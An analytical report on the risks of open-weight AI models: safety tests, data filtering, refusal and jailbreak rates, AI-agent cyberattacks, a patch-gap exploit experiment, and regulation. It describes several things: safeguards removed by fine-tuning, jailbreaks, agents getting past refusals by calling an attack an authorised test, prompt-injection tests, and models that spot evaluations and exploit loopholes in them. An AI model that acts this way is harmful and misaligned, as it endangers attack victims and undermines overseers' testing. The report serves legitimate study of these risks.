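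Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often fail to specify which attacker a safety test is supposed to represent, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare. OpenAI described its attacker in more detail, but the study simulated a well-funded team of experts, while the High threshold in biology is about novices. Wallace and colleagues treat the study's result as an upper limit on what a novice could do. That reasoning works when the expert team fails to reach the threshold, but if the team had succeeded, the result would have shown little about novices.

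Zhang also cites one of the study's biology scores, writing that gpt-oss-120b did "just 1.2 percentage points worse" than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. He attributes this to Wallace and colleagues, but their text puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3. The model card, however, lists o3 as the highest-scoring model on this test.

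A footnote in the paper by Wallace and colleagues explains that the two OpenAI documents differ because they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released one. Both documents give the exact scores in charts, so the 1.2 points may come from the model card's chart or from a version of gpt-oss without the full biology training.

A difference of about a point in either direction is too small to rank the two models. All the models scored above 63%, the cutoff for the top fifth of individual experts, but none beat the 80% that the experts achieved when OpenAI counted their most common answer to each question. This was the internal test on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss compared best with o3, so citing it alone makes the two models look closer than they do in the whole study.

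### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training text

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. If the model never learned the answer, an attacker has to train it on that information, which should be harder than removing the refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but for some of them the researchers filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the training text.

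The filter used a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 biology documents. Its strict form removed every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder form, used in the last phase of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but is not itself dangerous. The test had a serious flaw, because choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model did not see the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better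 than chance.

The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension. Biologists might notice more of a difference, because the researchers preferred to remove too much material rather than too little, and much of what they targeted also has legitimate uses.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of biological text, in 10,000 steps. Attackers had undone earlier protections, added after pretraining, within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after all 10,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also left them unaffected, though it quickly wore away circuit breaking, a leading protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. This matters because honest users may otherwise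 remove a safeguard by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

The attack was small, however. It used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost at most a few hundred dollars to rent. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had a budget of at least a million dollars. The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much training would break the protection.

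A simpler way round the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring about a novice who can find a scientific paper but can't follow it. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology model's improvement to removing refusals and adding a web browser, which also suggests that looking things up matters.

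The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but did not do this for its closed model o4-mini. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests, in line with their similar general ability. This is compatible with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter flagged. OpenAI left about half of the affected data in place, which may have been enough because a model may not need to see a fact many times to learn it.

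Together, these experiments suggest that filtering training data has to be thorough to be very useful. They don't show whether thorough filtering would work as well in a very large model, which might be able to infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot published a comparison for a model about 400 times larger, on hacking rather than biology. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's developers saw its ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily as they scaled up post-training. According to Maier's newsletter, the company traced this rise to security material in the general text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)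 quotes the company as aiming to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four results:

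| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which all fit a test with 21 tasks, although 42 or 63 would also fit. If there were 21, the cut lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

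Even at face value, the effect is modest. Further training had raised the score by 57 percentage points from K3's level, and the cut removed about a sixth of that gain. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to do what the uncut version does in three, and attackers can often make another attempt. UK AISI's finding that the released model performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks also suggests that it retains a great deal of ability.

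The cut made more difference to how K3.1 Pro compares with other models. On this test, the uncut version would have been ahead of DeepSeek's open model, while the released version is slightly behind it. Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI made much the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, but Moonshot changed its model to fit the argument. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. A cut like this may slow the spread a little, but it does not prevent the public from getting the ability.

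Two differences probably explain why Moonshot's filtering had less effect than O'Brien and colleagues' did. First, O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before training began, while Moonshot started from K3, which it had already trained. Second, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake and test a theory about it has most of what it needs to exploit the mistake, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. A biological fact that appears in a limited number of documents is easier to leave out.

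Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison, but he values it as a rare case of a developer publishing results with and without a safety measure. He suggests asking other developers to do the same, which seems reasonable, especially if they also publish the number of tasks.

### How often open models refuse

Refusals still matter because many people use models without modifying them. In its released form, gpt-oss-120b resisted known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, about as well as o4-mini. Both gave safe answers at least 97% of the time in each category that OpenAI tested. But gpt-oss was worse at obeying a host's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, it followed the host's instructions in 78% of cases, compared with 92% for o4-mini, so a business that builds on gpt-oss can rely less on written instructions to keep users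 within limits. The good jailbreak results also did not predict how the model would behave once modified, since OpenAI's own researchers reduced its refusals to nearly zero.

CAISI tested the refusals of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It first gave the model 30 hacking requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it 10 long tasks with no malicious framing that involved building working exploits, and it refused none.

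On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in greater detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show that the model was willing to help, but not that its help would be useful.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. This seems to conflict with the refusals that CAISI recorded, but the wording of the tasks may explain the difference. A model can recognise a request that is openly criminal, but many steps in an attack look like ordinary security work. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it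 from attempting exploits or offensive operations when UK AISI and CAISI tested it that July, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound because it tried to misuse the model only through prompts. It left the trained refusals in place, but someone with the weights could remove them. A jailbreak written for the model might also have worked better than the public ones CAISI used. A determined person could therefore probably get answers from GLM-5.2 close to 100% of the time. What they could do with those answers depends on the model's knowledge and skill, which refusal tests don't measure.

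CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a self-hosting user would run it. This is a fair comparison of what each group of users can do, but it does not show whether Z.AI's refusal training was worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the filters may account for much of the difference.

Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Next Web also reports.

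CAISI also tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 while it was working as an agent. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system developed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. Open weights undermine this safeguard less because it protects the person running the model, who wants it to work, although an attacker can practise on an identical copy.

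### How hard the testers tried

If testers fail to break a safeguard, others with more money, better data or a new idea may still succeed. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The experiments on open models ranged in effort from CAISI's prompts to OpenAI's simulated million-dollar attack, so a safeguard that survived one might not have survived another.

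Attackers can also put more work into a model after its release. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, the model solved a third of the tasks on the company's exploit test. Within three months, Moonshot had trained the same model further and raised its score to 90.5%. Few attackers have Moonshot's staff and computing power, but a government or a large company might, and K3's weights were already public. Testing K3 only as released would have greatly underestimated what a capable developer could get it to do.

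OpenAI found that extra training in hacking did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability, and attributed this partly to the extensive training the model had already received in working as an agent. This finding applies to the methods and data its researchers used in the summer of 2025, and may not hold for someone who applies 2026 methods to the same weights.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. According to Zhang, even Anthropic, which has a large testing team, said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Such uncertainty matters more for an open model because its developer cannot recall it.

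Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. This would make the results easier to use later, though it would not make the tests more thorough. OpenAI's finding, for instance, is in effect that a skilled team with about a million dollars and mid-2025 methods could not bring gpt-oss to the High level. Others can then judge how long that remains true as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve.

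## Reported misuse and defensive use

Safety tests estimate what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. Reports of actual misuse are harder to interpret because they often don't identify the model. Downloadable image generators have clearly made one kind of sexual abuse easier. In 2026, security companies described several real attacks in which AI agents did much of the hacking, but investigators have not traced any of the attacks discussed here to a self-hosted model.

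### The marginal-risk test

Arguments about open models often stop once someone has shown that a model can help with something harmful. Kapoor and colleagues consider this insufficient. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can a web search. Their test for marginal risk has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
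2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, they found six incomplete. They stress that the six are too weak to show that open models had increased the risk, but not necessarily wrong.

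They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low in early 2024 for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had used such tools for years, some of them free, and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models for this purpose. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

The test's result depends on the baseline. An open model may add a lot to what a search engine offers but very little to what a badly guarded closed model offers. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on which baseline to use. The test also doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

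### Sexual imagery and fraud

People faked sexual images with Photoshop long before today's models, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. According to Kapoor and colleagues, with open image models, users could also fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the tuned model, people with no technical skill could use it. Developers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily bypass the blocks. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents that clearly harmed the victims.

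Defenders can do little about the models themselves, because many run on a phone or laptop and nobody can recall existing copies. Kapoor and colleagues see more hope in acting against models tuned for abuse and against the spread of abusive images. The non-profit Stop NCII already coordinates their removal across websites, but it can't reach anonymous or encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues also mention the fear that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

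This is the strongest evidence of marginal harm from open models. However, it concerns image generators that people could download before 2024, so it is a poor guide to the effects of the language models that came close to the frontier in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for intimate imagery, scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

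Nobody knows what share of fraud involves open models, because a scam email normally contains no sign of which model wrote it. Closed services can add watermarks or other labels to their models' output. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model can leave these out or train them away, which makes fakes harder to trace. Some existing defences still work, such as spam filters, which can catch a phishing message whoever wrote it but don't help against a cloned voice on the telephone.

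### Attacks by AI agents in 2026

The clearest account of an attacker using a model with downloadable weights comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, free software that lets a model run commands on a computer. In one session in May 2026, the agent searched the internet for servers with known flaws, downloaded public attack code and tried it. It gave up on one program after failing to break into the only vulnerable server it had found. It then switched to a more popular program, checked about 40 addresses and found three vulnerable servers, but failed again because they required a login.

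The same attacker had more success by hand, using conventional tools to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says the AI's attempts failed by a narrow margin and that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The second claim seems generous, since the search checked about 40 addresses.

This attacker used the model through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the requests and closed the account. The case would have been much the same if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, so it is evidence about a permissive host.

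In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, describes an attack that did far more damage. An AI agent broke into one server, moved on to the victim's production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted entire databases and left a ransom note. It did not save the encryption key or send it to anyone, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom.

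Clark concludes that a language model ran the operation, because the attack code was full of comments explaining each decision and because the agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. He does not identify the model, which could have been open or closed. The agent searched for access keys to services including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's, and Clark notes that attackers can run such agents on stolen access.

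In July 2026 attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, said the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records over four days. The attack also extended to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (Egypt Independent, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed detecting AI-assisted attacks but said the affected bodies had "handled" them (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026).

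Dream said that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* names the software as Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Both work with open or closed models, so their use does not show that the attackers used open-weight models. Tenable lists DeepSeek among the free tools behind this group of attacks, but it specifically links only the attacker in Zhuhai to a DeepSeek model.

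Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. An official at Taiwan's internet registry called the incident the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. The ministry said it combined conventional hacking with AI agents. Tenable prefers the term "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets and assembled the system. It adds that the suspected link to China is based only on Dream's analysis.

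On the marginal-risk test, the existing risk was high. Taiwan's government counted an average of 2.6 million cyberattacks a day from China in 2025. The agents used familiar methods, such as guessing weak passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. Tenable, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, concludes that the agents added speed and scale but no new techniques. The added speed still matters because it gives defenders less time to react. But stronger passwords, better configuration and timely software updates would have stopped much of what the agents tried in all three cases.

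### Why self-hosted misuse rarely comes to light

Closed models have also been misused. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who built a hacking system around Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The system split a long attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several Claude agents. Anthropic could describe this in detail because it ran the model.

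| Attack | Model | Who ran the model | How the evidence emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic published it |
| Attacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | The agent put the attacker's files online by accident |
| Database extortion, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Sysdig captured the attack code |
| Taiwan's government, 2026 | Not named | Unknown | Dream recovered an archive of the attackers' files |

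In a fifth case, a group used an AI agent to help compromise six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Trend Micro, another security company, reconstructed the group's activities from leaked conversations.

When someone runs a private copy of a model, no host has records to search for misuse. In the Zhuhai case, Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had also tried OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. If the attacker had run an open model on a rented machine, investigators would have needed a leak, a mistake or traces on a victim's computer to discover this.

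Published reports could greatly overstate how often criminals use hosted models compared with self-hosted ones. Suppose hosts caught and reported one in ten cases of misuse on their own services, while investigators traced and reported one in a hundred cases involving private copies. If criminals used both equally often, there would be ten reports about hosted models for every report about a self-hosted one. The real rates are unknown, so a count of published cases can't show which kind of model criminals prefer.

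Hosts also miss misuse, partly because looking for software flaws is often legitimate work, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. The agents in the Taiwan attack got past their model's safeguards by describing the operation as an authorised test.

### Epoch AI's patch experiment

Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. During this interval, called the patch gap, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. The experiment had no victims, but the model's exploits worked.

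The model succeeded against all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything else. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 is the cost of repeating an attack after the preparation is done. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome without breaking into it, though they think better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so similar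 attacks should now be harder.

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.AI itself, refused a request. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could just as easily make the same claim. In separate tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. This result is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while an attacker needs only one way into each release. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3. Its open release therefore lets many more people attempt such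 attacks, and nobody can cut them off.

Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, which may not be fast enough. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and reaches every user with the next update. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit will have it ready before the update in five cases out of seven. One who needs 12 hours will have it ready in 13 out of 14. In practice, fixes often take longer to reach users, because some wait in test versions and some users delay updates.

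Even with daily updates, the 12-hour attacker would succeed half the time on these assumptions. Developers would gain more by keeping a fix private until they can ship it, which Ament and colleagues also recommend, but this is awkward for open-source projects because they normally develop their code in public. Keeping source code secret may not protect other software for long either. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 21 Windows patches into complete attacks without the source code. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open models can do this, but they expect them to get better at it.

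### What defenders gain

Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a breach of its own systems that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping. Investigating a breach means examining attack code, which a safety filter can easily misclassify as an attack. The open model had a real marginal benefit in this case because it provided help that the closed models did not.

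Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. The company published these figures on the day it announced GLM-5.3, when it had good reason to emphasise the benefits. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Closed models find many flaws too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in February 2026, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. Through Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview, trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Much of the defensive benefit of AI therefore doesn't require open weights. Open weights most help people who are refused access to closed services, can't afford them, or can't send them their data.

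Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Each is right about a different kind of defender. When a model finds a flaw in Firefox or Linux, a small team can fix it for millions of users, which supports Delangue's view. But someone still has to install the fix. In the attack Clark described, the agent exploited a flaw documented in 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. The victim needed someone to update an old system, not a better way to find flaws, and a small organisation may have nobody to do the updating. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts tended to think AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

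These events also weaken the low 2024 estimate of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance. Project Glasswing gave defenders better tools for a time, but Fasano and colleagues think that period ended with GLM-5.3.

### Who can misuse the largest models

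Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. That is probably true of fine-tuning, but it is less true of running a model, because anyone can pay a host for access, as Epoch AI did.

An attacker who wanted privacy could rent a server that can hold GLM-5.3 for about $54 an hour at November 2026 prices. Even the full 48 hours of Epoch AI's experiment would cost about $2,600, which many criminals could afford. However, one rented server might work more slowly than the hosted services, and the rental company would have a payment record.

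Smaller versions reduce the hardware needed. Z.AI has released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need 160 gigabytes, too much for a gaming card but far less than a data-centre server holds. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run this model day and night, and that it needs hardly any human help for malicious work. The claim about cost is reasonable, but the claim about human help goes beyond the evidence, because Epoch AI tested the full GLM-5.3 rather than Flash, and the AI-run attacks from Zhuhai failed.

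Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than hardware. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they were experienced researchers who spent far more on preparation than on the final attacks. A beginner might not have managed that preparation. However, only one person needs to do it if they share the result. Tse and colleagues argue that once someone has removed a model's safeguards and shared the modified version, many others can use it. The same applies to attack software built around a model.

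### The absence of a catastrophe

None of the reports discussed here describes mass deaths or the lasting collapse of an essential service. That absence is more informative than the lack of reports about smaller crimes committed with self-hosted models, because people would notice such a disaster even if they never learned which model had contributed to it. Victims of successful espionage, however, may not discover it for years.

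How reassuring the record is depends on how long a model has been available. If models of a certain kind led to catastrophes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability of seeing none in $t$ years would be

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

By early December 2026, DeepSeek-R1 had been public for almost 1.9 years. If models like it caused an average of one catastrophe a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 15%, so a rate that high is unlikely. GLM-5.3 had been public for little more than three months. At the same rate, the chance of seeing none would be about 76%, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that it is safe. Even R1's longer record can't rule out rarer catastrophes, because at a rate of one every 20 years, the chance of seeing none since its release would be about 91%.

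The formula assumes a constant rate, but the danger from a released model can grow as people build better software around it and computing gets cheaper. The danger could also shrink as defenders fix the flaws the model can find. For biological weapons, an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main barrier. The lack of an attack so far may therefore reflect how hard it is to acquire the materials and skill. If so, it is weak evidence of how much the models could help someone who already has both.

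## Laws, export controls and delayed releases

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so restrictions on open-weight models must either apply before publication or govern what people do with their copies. Between January 2025 and December 2026, governments and developers tried or proposed measures at four stages of a model's life cycle.

| When the measure acts | Main tools | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Effect once copies exist |
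|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Export controls on chips | Governments of countries that design or make the chips | Chip companies and their customers | Slows the next model and makes heavy use of existing ones dearer |
| Before release | Tests, thresholds, delays | The developer, or a government with power over it | Developers | None |
| At release | Export rules for models | The developer's government | Developers and hosts | None on published weights |
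| After release | Bans on use, disclosure rules, criminal law | The user's government | Companies, contractors, hosts and any criminals it catches | Continues, but misses private use that nobody detects |

### Limits on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the limits against chip companies and exporters. DeepSeek nevertheless trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Smugglers have also taken Nvidia chips to China, in some cases without punishment, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

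Chinese developers can also use domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings* treats GLM-5.2 as proof that a company can produce a model of this class entirely on Chinese hardware. It adds that Huawei's chips don't match Nvidia's in speed or scale, so the export controls probably still raise costs.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that whether such controls work depends on their aim. A government with a "frontier target" wants to limit who can build the most advanced systems at any given time. Those systems may need hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. A "fixed-capability target" means keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. This gets harder every year because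 the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling.

A simple model shows how quickly a disadvantage in computing wears off. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of $r$ each year, and a developer has $k$ times less computing than the leader. It reaches the leader's level after

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

If a developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computing needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, the delay is about 1.3 years. A hundredfold disadvantage only doubles the delay. The actual lag in 2026 was shorter than either figure, probably in part because developers with less computing power could also copy methods.

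Chip controls do little to restrict the use of a model that is already public. They can make the model expensive to serve to millions of people, but 16 H200 chips are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an attacker can rent suitable hardware by the hour.

### European and Californian duties on developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and it covers foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. Article 53 mainly requires developers to document the model for regulators, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The European Commission's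 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission, so Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models against theft, which makes little sense when the weights are public.

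Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. Larger open models probably exceed it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

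Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop the developer from offering it and lead European hosts to drop it, but would not remove private copies. Among Chinese developers, the Commission has the most leverage over those that also sell a hosted service in Europe. Tse and colleagues note that a company that changes a model enough to alter its capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the new version, and so takes on responsibility for it.

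California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

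SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but it does not let California block a release. R1 would have needed about 25 times as much training compute to meet the law's definition of a frontier model. If a Chinese company with no assets in California released a model that did meet it, the state might struggle to collect a penalty. Congress could also limit the law's reach. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

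### The White House framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes a voluntary approach. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or publishing models.

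Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and does not restrict open models after release. The framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. During the review, developers have to limit their own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. None of these conditions could continue after a developer published the weights.

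The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). In October the framework was still unpublished and its coverage was unclear, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions*.

Extending the framework would not cover the strongest open models unless Chinese developers chose to take part. One lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. American companies cooperate partly to stay on good terms with their government, an incentive that Moonshot and Alibaba lack. If only American developers of open models had to wait for reviews, Chinese rivals could gain an advantage.

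For closed models, however, the review could help defenders prepare. If trusted partners get a model a month before the public does, they can spend that month using it to look for flaws. They get no head start if only the government has access during that month, for its own testing.

### Z.AI's delay and its framework with Concordia AI

Developers can also delay their own releases. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings in the meantime. Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement.

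The partners could have used those 11 days to find and fix some flaws. But UK AISI thought open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and the delay was only 5% to 9% of that. Attackers also already had GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as the delayed model, so the delay held back only the newer post-training.

Tse and colleagues present this release as an example to follow in their November 2026 framework. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the company is in effect praising its own conduct. The proposals are still stricter than most developers' current practice. Developers would assess four things before release: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced team could get it to do after modification, and how much harm society can absorb. Under the framework, a release is too dangerous when the combined risk from the first three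 exceeds the fourth.

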